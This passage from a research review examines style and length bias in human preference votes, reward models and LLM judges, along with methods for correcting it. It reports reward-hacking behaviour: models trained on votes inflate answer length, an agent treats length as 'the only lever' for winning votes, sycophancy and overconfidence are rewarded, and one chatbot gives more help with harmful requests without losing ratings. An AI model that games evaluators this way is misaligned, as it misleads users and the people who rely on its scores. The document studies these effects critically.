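Across all five features, models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. Some of that disagreement is noise, because each majority came from only three people. If 60% of the population preferred one answer, a majority of three would still choose the other 35% of the time, so a model that always agreed with the population would seem to disagree with people that often. The noise would matter less for lists, where people had a clear preference. The scoring also counts a tie as a vote against the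 altered answer, which may make people look more resistant to these features than they are.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared the controlled pairs with 2,500 ordinary pairs from the data used to train the reward models. When only one answer in an ordinary pair had lists, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Lists were much more strongly associated with preference in the controlled pairs, while jargon was less strongly associated and the associations for length, sycophancy and vagueness hardly changed. People may therefore like lists more than the ordinary data suggest. Alternatively, they suggest, people may notice a feature more when little else differs, which is also the weakness of showing voters the same answer twice. The controlled and ordinary pairs also had different raters and questions.

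### Testing length on people

The most direct evidence on length comes from a follow-up to *JudgmentBench* with twelve attorneys. In the original comparisons, the better document was nearly always longer, so no regression could separate length from quality. The researchers therefore had the model write the weaker document again, making it longer than the better one by about the original difference. If the better document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 2,000. The attorneys then judged pairs they had seen before, with the longer version in place of the original weaker document.

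| Opponent of the best document | Judgments | Best document won originally | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality level | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Middle quality level | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

A simple calculation divides the original lead between length and everything else. Suppose being longer adds L percentage points to a document's win rate and being better adds Q:

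50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the best document's lead was associated with its length. The estimate is rough because there were only twelve attorneys, and the 95% interval for the remaining share, attributed to quality, is 6% to 57%. The longer versions were also new documents rather than padded copies, so they may have contained more useful analysis. Asking the attorneys to judge some unchanged pairs again would have shown how much their votes shift on a second reading.

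The effect of length was hard to see in the original votes. The better document won 64.0% of the time in the quarter of comparisons with the smallest gaps in length, and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. The attorneys may have responded to which document was longer rather than to how much longer it was.

Length also affects how much people trust an answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a language model's answers to exam and trivia questions and asked how likely each was to be right. In one experiment, 179 participants read explanations of three different lengths, with three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Someone who can't check the facts could easily vote for a longer answer for the same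 reason, though the participants in this study weren't choosing between answers.

Studies of edited scientific writing give weaker evidence, because editing can change the content too. Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) tended to find a language model's versions clearer and more exciting than the human originals, though they still preferred many of the originals. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants chose an abstract edited by a language model over one written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. That preference came from participants who knew how each abstract had been written, while those who had to guess showed no significant preference. The labels therefore seem to have influenced participants' choices more than the prose did.

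The human studies are small compared with the number of votes on Arena. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected about 1,500 judgments, divided among five features, and the lawyers made 300. In both studies the researchers supplied the tasks, and nobody needed the answers. A person who asks an arena how to fix a bicycle has a reason to read for content, so style could matter less than it did in these experiments, but it could matter more if that person is in a hurry and skims both answers.

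## Removing style from reward models

A bias towards long answers can put an arena's models in the wrong order without changing their answers. But if a reward model trained on the same votes rewards length, a model trained with it will give longer answers, whether or not they get better.

Training can also turn a slight preference into a near-certainty. Developers usually add a penalty, weighted by a number k, for moving away from the starting model. In theory, the trained model then writes each answer with a probability proportional to:

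old probability × e^(reward / k)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write a short answer and a long one of the same quality, and the reward model scores the long one 0.25 higher. That is about the bonus LMSYS estimated for one standard deviation of length, and it means people would choose the long answer 56% of the time. The trained model writes the long answer 92% of the time with k at 0.1, and 99% of the time with k at 0.05.

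### From votes to longer answers

In Anthropic's older HH-RLHF dataset, the preferred answers average 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on these votes, and its answers came out about twice as long as those in the data. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't train a separate reward model. The trained model still has an implicit reward, which is a constant k times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before.

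This implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers that the trained models wrote. A developer who checked only the original data for length bias would have missed most of it.

Separate reward models can also exaggerate the bias in the votes. *ODIN* (2024), by researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, reports tests on pairs of answers where people had preferred the longer one 66% of the time. Its accuracy figures imply that an ordinary reward model chose the longer answer about 78% of the time.

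The problem persisted after these early experiments. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning against a reward model raised the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on one benchmark. Training with rescaled rewards kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, so the model didn't need the extra length to improve.

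### Changing the training data

The simplest remedy is to balance the votes. Suppose people chose the longer answer in 660 of 1,000 pairs. If the developer deletes 320 of those 660 pairs at random, longer and shorter answers each win 340 times, so length alone no longer predicts the winner.

But the deletion multiplies the longer answer's odds of winning by 340/660, or 0.52, in every kind of pair. If the longer answer includes a necessary explanation and people chose it 66% of the time, it wins only 50% of the remaining votes. If two equally good answers originally split the votes evenly, the longer one now wins 34%. A reward model trained on the balanced data would learn to penalize length itself. Singhal and colleagues tried balancing and other changes to the data in 2023. According to *ODIN*, these changes either made the reward model less accurate or left much of the correlation with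 length.

A more recent approach adds new pairs instead of deleting old ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them, and the reward model learns to score the better version higher.

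The better version may also be longer, so training on these pairs alone could make the reward model favour length. Crome therefore reuses pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labels them as ties. For example, two explanations of photosynthesis, one clearer and longer than the other, might appear under a question about tax returns. Neither answers the question, so they should get the same score. The developer doesn't have to list the style features, so the method could also reduce biases nobody has thought of.

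Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. These gains don't show that it removed the reward for length. A reward model could learn not to reward length in irrelevant answers and still reward it in relevant ones. Crome also relies on a language model to identify what counts as substance and to change one quality at a time. The rewrites may change other qualities too, a problem RATE addresses by rewriting twice.

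### A separate score for length

*ODIN* changes the reward model instead of the data. The reward model gives each answer two scores, one for quality (Q) and one for length (L), and its training minimizes the sum of three terms:

- the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with Q + L as the answer's total score
- |correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length
- a measure of overlap between the internal weights that produce Q and L

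The first term makes the two scores together predict the votes. The second pushes everything related to length into L, and the third helps keep the scores separate. The developer then discards L and trains the language model on Q alone.

The correlation between the remaining score and length was close to zero. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with people's choices.

| Pairs | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
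|---|---|---|
| All | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| People preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| People preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The small overall loss combines a 6.1-point gain where people preferred the shorter answer with a 4.4-point loss where they preferred the longer one. Some of those longer answers presumably won because they were more complete.

ODIN also removed less of the bias than the correlation suggests. The figures in the table imply that it still chose the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, more often than people did. This is possible because the training measures the correlation across answers to many different prompts. Length and score can be uncorrelated across all those answers even if the longer of two answers to the same prompt usually scores higher.

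Language models trained with ODIN's quality score did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model when their answers were about equally long. GPT-4 was the main judge, and eight college students agreed with it in a smaller comparison.

### Subtracting the length trend

A developer can also correct the scores of a finished reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a score has two parts:

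reward = calibrated reward + b(length)

Estimating b involves scoring thousands of answers, plotting the scores against length and fitting a smooth curve. The calibrated reward is an answer's score minus the curve's value at that answer's length. Suppose answers of 500 characters average 1.0 and answers of 2,000 characters average 1.6. A 2,000-character answer that scores 1.8 is 0.2 above the curve, and a 500-character answer that scores 1.3 is 0.3 above it, so the shorter answer gets the higher calibrated reward.

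The method needs no new training, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, it raised the average RewardBench score by 3.11 points. The method assumes that, on average, the true quality of two answers doesn't depend on their lengths. If longer answers are also more complete, the curve includes the value of the extra information and the calibration subtracts it, which is another case of omitted-attribute bias.

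In the earlier example with completeness, length was worth 0.2 per standard deviation and completeness 0.8, but the regression estimated 0.6 for length. Suppose a model adds a warning about drug interactions to an answer, making the answer one standard deviation longer and 0.4 standard deviations more complete. The warning raises the uncorrected reward by 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.52. A correct adjustment would subtract 0.2, leaving 0.32 for the useful information. Subtracting 0.6 leaves −0.08, so the model learns to omit the warning.

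### A length term in the training objective

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so Park and colleagues put length into the equation that links the implicit rewards to the votes:

log-odds that A beats B = (reward of A − reward of B) + α × (length of A − length of B)

This has the same form as the arena's style-adjusted regression, except that each answer's implicit reward replaces each model's strength. The length term accounts for part of a long answer's win, so training raises that answer's probability by less, while a win by a short answer has more influence than before.

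An arena estimates its length coefficient from the votes, but Park and colleagues set theirs, α, by hand. For HH-RLHF they used values up to 0.01 per token. At 0.01, 100 extra tokens change the log-odds by 1, which equals 174 rating points. A rough calculation from the average lengths and their spread suggests that a coefficient about a tenth as large would fit the votes. The term therefore serves more to limit length during training than to estimate what voters like.

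With the length term, the average answer length stayed much closer to the starting model's. When Park and colleagues added the term and kept everything else the same, GPT-4's ratings didn't change significantly. Getting similar ratings with shorter answers is an improvement, because GPT-4 tends to favour longer ones. Ordinary DPO can keep answers short if k is large, but a large k also limits every other change to the model. Models trained with the length term had win rates nearly 20% higher in dialogue and 15% higher in summarization than models that relied on a large k to keep answers short.

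These experiments used one small model and two datasets. Park and colleagues note that their method works only on a feature the developer has chosen to penalize. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a later variant performed better with answers 10% to 40% shorter.

### More data and larger reward models

Some of the bias fades with more training data alone. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Early in training, a model identified the preferred answer 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. With more data, accuracy kept rising when the preferred answer was shorter and stayed about the same when it was longer.

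As the data and the reward model grew, the correlation between the model's choices and length or markdown tended to fall. It stayed higher than the correlation in the votes themselves, so the model still exaggerated the link between style and preference. Wang and colleagues explain that length is easy to learn and predicts the preferred response in most pairs. To improve further, the model has to learn from the exceptions, which depend more on content.

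A less biased reward model can look worse when tested on ordinary votes. Wang and colleagues found that, without style adjustment, more training data did not help their models predict Chatbot Arena votes, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than one with 7 billion. When they added the arena's four original style features to the prediction, the larger model did better, although more data still didn't help. The adjustment mattered more as the reward models grew, probably because the larger models' scores had moved further from the voters' style preferences. It made little difference on a dataset labelled by trained annotators under strict guidelines.

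A developer who picks the reward model that best predicts raw arena votes may therefore pick one that is more biased towards style.

### Which biases remain

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older reward model, based on the language model DeBERTa, and four that ranked near the top of a recent benchmark. To test for length bias, they used school maths problems with three answers each: a correct one averaging 171 words, a wrong one averaging 184, and a wordier version of the correct one averaging 477. A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is the original or the wordier version.

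| Reward model | Short correct answer wins | Long correct answer wins | Long correct answer wins after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length, and it did well on long correct answers only because they were long. The four newer models were biased toward short answers. AllenAI's model ranked a long correct answer above a short incorrect one only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Fein and colleagues point out that AllenAI and Skywork both chose their training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and that such efforts can overcorrect.

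The correction in the last column works inside the reward model. Just before it computes a score, the reward model represents the answer as a list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues average these lists for long answers and for short ones, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that represents verbosity. They then remove that direction from every answer:

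corrected h = h − (p · h) × p

For AllenAI's model, the correction cut the gap between short and long correct answers from 25.0 to 6.4 points. It made no significant difference to Skywork-Llama-8B. On RewardBench 2, a broader test, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and AllenAI's model fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the correction doesn't significantly harm accuracy, but their statistical test allowed a loss of up to 5 points.

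All five reward models also penalized uncertainty. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" made it 22.6 percentage points less likely, on average, to score above a wrong one. Removing a direction for uncertainty brought this penalty close to zero.

The same method failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. On one set of questions, the correction reduced that rate for Skywork-Qwen-8B from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also reduced how often the model followed the user when the model had been wrong and the user was right, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The reward model seems to represent agreement with a user in much the same way whether the user is right or wrong.

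Bias for or against the writing style of particular language models is also hard to correct, since a developer can't remove it by counting words or headings. Every reward model tested tended to give higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Across all ten language models in the test, though, the correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value.

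### A second test of calibration

Fein and colleagues also retested Huang and colleagues' calibration method. They had a small language model write 64 answers to each prompt and each reward model pick the best one. When they pooled the answers to all the AlpacaEval prompts, calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

Among the 64 answers to the same prompt, however, the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. After calibration, all four newer models favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. On maths problems, calibration pushed the same four models towards longer answers, and the accuracy of the answers chosen by AllenAI's model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

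The calibration fits one curve to answers from many prompts. If answers to prompts that need long answers also tend to score higher, the curve counts the higher scores as an effect of length, even if length doesn't affect scores among answers to the same prompt. ODIN's correlation term has the same weakness.

Fein and colleagues' correction brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero and raised average accuracy on the maths problems from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole gain came from the DeBERTa model, and the other four changed by no more than 0.2 points. In AlpacaEval's length-controlled comparison, answers chosen by the corrected AllenAI model won only 46.2% of the time against those chosen by the original.

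### What shorter answers can cost

The clearest measured drawback comes from *Reward Bias Substitution* by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026). They trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty settings, including one with no penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
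|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The answers became 17% shorter, and the model got more questions wrong while expressing more confidence. Accuracy and confidence did not change when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. Scores on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, which suggests that the model still had much of its knowledge but used it less well in open-ended answers. The experiment used one small language model and one reward model, so the loss in accuracy could be smaller with other models.

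Lamparth and colleagues argue that penalizing one feature redirects training towards other features that the reward model favours. Reward models already penalize expressions of doubt, and cutting these also shortens an answer, so a length penalty adds to the reward for sounding certain. A length penalty could also increase sycophancy. In 14,375 answers to people asking whether they had behaved badly, the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, sycophancy did not increase significantly in the training experiment.

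They also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training, and none had measured enough to show that a method removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or lowering quality. Quality fell in at least one setting in five of them, including their own earlier work with Fein. Another twelve reported better answers but tracked too few other features to show whether the bias had moved, and the remaining thirteen did not measure the quality of the resulting answers.

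Testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't show whether the correction will improve a particular language model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction, with identical results on the fixed set, can improve one language model and harm another, because the two start out writing different answers. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two language models, or to select among their answers, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. A bias could still move to a feature that nobody measured.

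## Checking whether adjusted rankings track helpfulness

Reducing a reward model's length bias did not always make it better, and adjusting a ranking for style may not make it better either. Any style adjustment moves some models up and others down, so a change in order alone isn't evidence that the ranking has improved. To find out whether the adjusted ranking tracks helpfulness better than the raw one, an analyst has to compare both with a measure of helpfulness that doesn't come from the votes.

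### What would count as a check

The most direct measure of helpfulness is task success. Researchers give people a problem, let them work with a model's answer, and record whether they solve it and how long they take. A confident wrong answer that wins votes would do badly on this test. But the method needs tasks with a clear end point, which many arena prompts lack, such as requests for career advice or a birthday poem.

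Verified correctness is easier to collect. An expert can check an answer, or a program can compare it with a known solution, as most benchmarks do. Neither method measures whether the reader can follow the answer, and benchmark scores can also depend on presentation. In RSI Arena, the experiment in which ten AI agents each trained a chatbot, one benchmark consists of hard science questions and requires answers to end with the line "Answer: X". Huang and colleagues report that one chatbot left out that line in 1,504 of 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%, while the untrained base model scored 14.6%.

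Researchers can also ask people whether an answer helped after they have had time to use it, since opinions change with experience. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), beginners attempted laboratory tasks with language models or with ordinary internet access. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model users became less convinced that the models had helped them, while the internet users became more convinced that models would have helped. A vote cast within a minute of reading can't reflect that experience. Later ratings can still miss errors, though, because a person who never discovers an error remains satisfied.

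All these measures also need a fair comparison between models, which usage logs don't provide when people choose models that suit their tastes. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, prove that a small randomized experiment can solve this problem if the researcher can also rerun every model on stored prompts. The experiment assigns models at random and shows how well answers of different kinds work for users. The reruns show which answers each model would have written. A model's value on a prompt is then the average predicted outcome over its rerun answers:

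value of model a on prompt x = average of r(x, m) over the answers m that a writes to x

Here r(x, m) is the average outcome in the experiment for answer m to prompt x. The large, biased logs can make the estimate more precise, but the proof doesn't depend on them. The proof covers single answers and not long conversations, in which the user's replies influence what the model writes next.

### Agreement with other voters

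The best-known evidence for style adjustment comes from AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers. Dubois and colleagues compared its ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's in 2024. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Adjusting for length raised the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. (The increase narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, with p = 0.07.)

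The arena did not yet adjust for style, so this result shows closer agreement with voters who favoured long answers. Removing the whole effect of length still improved the match, probably because the AI judge favoured length more than the voters did, or because developers had tuned their models to that judge. Removing only part of the effect might have improved the match further.

Dubois and colleagues call the arena a "silver standard" and warn that internet users may favor surface features over qualities such as factuality. Two rankings can agree because they share a mistake. If neither the judge nor the voters notice a wrong cooking temperature in an answer, a correlation of 0.98 between their rankings won't reveal the error.

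### The French arena against seven benchmarks

Zilinskas and colleagues made the most direct comparison of raw and adjusted rankings with outside measures. They used seven benchmarks that don't use arena votes and matched models in each with those in the French government's arena only when the versions were the same. The broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many tests. The table shows each ranking's correlation with each benchmark. The full adjustment covers length and language as well as formatting.

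| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting adjusted | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
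| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, but every 95% interval for the change includes zero. For the Epoch index, the interval runs from −0.079 to +0.054, so the data are compatible with a modest loss or a slightly smaller gain. The interval for FrontierMath ends exactly at zero.

The seven falls in correlation are not independent, because each test compares the same two rankings and many of the same models probably appear in several benchmarks. If the adjustment misplaces one or two widely tested models, the correlation can fall on every benchmark at once. The chance of seven falls therefore can't be calculated as if they were seven fair coin tosses, which all land tails less than 1% of the time.

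Even a clear fall in the correlation would not prove that formatting helps readers. Suppose the newest models are the most capable and also happen to use the most bold text. A ranking that rewards bold text would then match the capability benchmarks more closely. Removing that reward would lower the correlation even if the bold text had not helped any readers. The full adjustment has the same problem with length.

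The benchmarks also test skills that many arena users never ask models to use. A model can improve at advanced mathematics without getting better at explaining a rental contract. The raw ranking's correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch index therefore doesn't measure how closely that ranking tracks helpfulness to the people who voted.

Zilinskas and colleagues also compared their rankings with four from LMArena, two of them style-adjusted. Adjusting for formatting raised all four correlations by 0.008 to 0.072, again with intervals that include zero. The correlation with LMArena's adjusted ranking for French prompts rose most, which is unsurprising because removing similar features from two sets of votes should make the results more alike. The full adjustment lowered all four correlations, and the fall from 0.792 to 0.710 against LMArena's raw overall ranking was larger than chance would readily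 explain. Overall, adjusting for formatting made the rankings agree slightly more with other voters and slightly less with capability tests, while the full adjustment mostly reduced agreement with both.

### GPT-5.3 from 47th to first

Readers of the French arena's public leaderboard can switch the adjustment on and off. Zilinskas and colleagues recorded the effect on 27 July 2026, when the site ranked 112 models.

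| Model | Raw rank | Adjusted rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

Someone who follows AI would probably expect GPT-5.3 near the top and the older Mistral model further down, so the adjusted order looks more sensible. Zilinskas and colleagues call this face validity and point out that the expectation comes from earlier beliefs and other evaluations. If analysts keep changing the list of style features until the ranking looks right, the result will confirm whatever they already believed.

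The adjusted ranking also has some surprising results. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 154.9 on the Epoch index and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 140.3, but voters ranked Flash ten places higher, and the adjustment widened that gap to fifteen. The benchmark comparison doesn't cover the two most striking moves, those of GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, because neither model has a matching entry in the Epoch index.

GPT-5.3's rise also depends heavily on which features the regression includes. On the research version of the data, adjusting for formatting alone raised it 18 places, while the full adjustment raised it 43. The live leaderboard adjusts for both formatting and length, so GPT-5.3's first place there is the result of a decision to treat length as style.

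### Rankings that barely change

In other datasets the adjustment hardly changes the ranking. Prolific rebuilt its HUMAINE ranking of 51 models after removing the estimated effects of sycophancy, length and ungrounded confidence. The adjusted ranking, which Prolific calls a "taste board", has a correlation of 0.99 with the ordinary one. The first four places stay the same, but Claude Opus 4.7 rises from ninth to sixth and Gemini 2.5 Pro drops from fifth to tenth. Prolific explains that the models that rely most on flattery were already near the bottom, so removing the effect of flattery moves few of the leaders.

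Prolific treats the adjusted ranking as a proxy for quality, though it calls the ranking experimental. The adjusted ranking uses the same votes as the unadjusted one, and a language model supplied the scores for sycophancy and the other features. No outside measure confirms that Gemini 2.5 Pro belongs in tenth place rather than fifth.

A correlation of 0.99 also leaves more room for a difference in validity than one might think. Suppose the raw ranking has a correlation of 0.70 with true helpfulness. The algebra of correlations limits the adjusted ranking's correlation with helpfulness to this range:

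0.99 × 0.70 ± √((1 − 0.99²) × (1 − 0.70²)) = 0.69 ± 0.10

The adjusted ranking could therefore be noticeably better than the raw one, at 0.79, or noticeably worse, at 0.59. These are extreme cases, but they show that similar rankings can differ in how well they track helpfulness.

Comparing rankings can also miss a problem that affects every model. If all developers made their models a little more flattering, both the raw and the adjusted rankings would stay the same while the answers got worse. Prolific makes this point about training on votes. It found no sign that newer models were more sycophantic, but a ranking could not have revealed such a change.

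HUMAINE measures satisfaction by having participants rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to use the winning model again. The average is 4.52 when nearly all their judgements favoured the winner and 4.27 when they preferred the loser on at least one quality. These ratings measure stated intention, not whether participants came back. Prolific groups the averages by how people reached their decision, so they don't show whether people were less satisfied when a model won through flattery or length.

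Doctors might seem better placed to reward substance. *MedArena* analyses 1,571 votes by 357 clinicians on answers to their own medical questions. Ratings with and without style adjustment have a correlation of 0.96, and the paper concludes that presentation doesn't drive the ranking. The order at the top still changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first to third, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from second to first. The ratings of the ten models in the detailed results range over more than 300 points, so a leader can lose 46 points, as Flash Thinking did, without much effect on the overall correlation. (The confidence intervals of the leading models overlap, so the change in order may be noise.)

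The clinicians gave reasons for 153 of their votes. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Some clinicians caught serious errors, such as an invented feature in a microscope image. But the median time spent on a comparison was 55 seconds, which leaves little time to look up a guideline, and nobody checked the winning answers separately. *MedArena* lists as a limitation that clinicians may have preferred persuasive but incorrect answers. A stable ranking shows that the choice of adjustment matters little for these models, but not that either version puts the most medically reliable model first.

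### Longer answers and better answers

RSI Arena put the same ten chatbots through benchmarks and human votes twice. To measure benchmark progress, Huang and colleagues calculate how much of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's own finished version each chatbot has closed, taking the median across twelve benchmarks. In the first round, this measure correlated at 0.73 with the raw human ratings and 0.72 with the style-adjusted ones. The correlations were nearly the same even though the adjustment changed some ratings by about 90 points.

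Agreement with the raw human ratings varied widely between benchmarks. The correlation was 0.95 for WildBench, where a language model grades chat answers, 0.77 for the science questions in GPQA Diamond, and 0.10 and −0.30 for two mathematics competitions. With only ten chatbots, a correlation between about −0.65 and 0.65 could easily be chance. The chatbot with the best score in one of the mathematics competitions came eighth in the human ratings. It reasoned at length before answering, and in 8.6% of its answers the reasoning used up the available space, so the site had to request a final answer separately.

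Each agent then received the votes on its own chatbot and had three days to improve it. The table shows four of the results. The gap is the chatbot's adjusted rating minus the adjusted rating of NVIDIA's version, which was the same in both rounds.

| Agent that trained the chatbot | Median answer in tokens | Adjusted gap | Change in benchmark progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61 → 508 | −207 → −35 | +4 points |
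| Step 5 Preview | 326 → 322 | −160 → −62 | +1 point |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 342 → 460 | −92 → −24 | −18 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 519 → 305 | +1 → +7 | +11 points |

With style adjustment, DeepSeek's chatbot made the largest gain, 172 points, while its typical answer became eight times as long. Without the adjustment, its gap shrank by 305 points, from −386 to −81. The adjustment thus attributed the 133-point difference to length and formatting.

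Those 172 points may be a real improvement. A 61-token answer is two or three sentences, and many visitors had asked for an analysis, an explanation or advice, which often need more. In the first round, 21% of this chatbot's answers had fewer than 150 characters. Its scores also rose on some tests that don't depend on a reader's taste. It solved 26.9% of programming problems, up from 14.9%, and its score on a broad knowledge test rose from 57.9% to 62.7%. But its score on the science questions fell slightly, and the median gain of 4 points looks small beside the change in votes.

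The other possibility is that the adjustment was incomplete. The regression assumes that each step in relative length changes the log-odds by the same amount. If voters punish extremely short answers more than the regression predicts, the excess penalty stays in the chatbot's adjusted rating. That rating then rises when the answers reach a normal length, even if nothing else has changed. The length coefficient was also lower in the first round, and a higher one would have given the short-answer chatbot a larger correction and left a smaller gap to close.

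The gain of 172 points has a standard error of about 70, based on the published intervals and assuming the four ratings involved are independent. It is also likely to be an overestimate because it is the largest of ten gains.

Both explanations may be partly right, but results for the other chatbots show that length can't explain everything. Step 5 Preview's chatbot gained 98 points without writing longer answers, and GPT-6 Astra's kept its place while its answers became about 40% shorter. However, the Step chatbot's benchmark progress barely changed, so its voters may have rewarded something useful that the benchmarks don't measure or some aspect of presentation that the regression doesn't control for.

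Across all ten chatbots, the correlation between benchmark progress and adjusted ratings fell to 0.30 in the second round, and the correlation with raw ratings was 0.19. Changes in the two measures were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.19. MiniMax's chatbot shows why a benchmark is an imperfect check on the ratings. Much of its 18-point benchmark loss came from answers that no longer ended in the format the scoring program reads. But it also gave much more help with harmful requests than before, which did not lower its human ratings.

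One agent concluded from its votes that length was "the only lever" and encouraged its chatbot to write more. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask the old and new versions of each chatbot the same questions and have experts check the answers for correctness and completeness. Huang and colleagues have released the models, so other teams could run this test.

### Why an AI judge is a poor referee

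The 0.95 correlation with WildBench does not by itself validate the human rankings, because an LLM judge that shares voters' taste for presentation would agree with them whether or not the answers were good. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested whether LLM judges favor presentation, using Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a fixed baseline.

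They first compared rankings of eight leading models. Arena-Hard correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but at only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM. LiveBench and HELM, which both score answers against known solutions, correlated at 0.94 with each other. Eight models are too few to establish much, since a correlation below about 0.71 is not statistically significant, but the pattern matches the French data, where voters agreed more with other voters than with tests.

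Next they asked the judge to score answers on five qualities as well as overall. Across four judges, the style score's correlation with the overall score averaged 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. Because each judge gave both the quality scores and the overall score, a halo effect could explain part of this.

The experiment with altered answers avoids that problem. Feuer and colleagues changed one model's answers in a single respect, then measured how much its benchmark score fell.

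| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Blander, more repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge penalized a rude tone about seven times as heavily as a factual error. The results for the compressed answers are harder to interpret, because extreme compression can make an explanation harder to follow even if the rewriting model keeps every factual claim, as instructed.

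Feuer and colleagues also built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following and safety, all with known answers. They tested models on it before and after training on preferences. In one case the Arena-Hard score rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while the knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8. Safety improved from 43.9 to 48.9, so the training changed more than style, but the gain in the judge's preference was a misleading guide to what had improved.

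These experiments used the judge's unadjusted scores. They show why an adjustment is needed, but they didn't test whether adjusting for length and markdown would bring the judge into closer agreement with SOS-Bench. Adjusting for length would not increase the judge's small penalty for a false statement, because correcting one fact hardly changes the length of an answer.

### Preferences against task success

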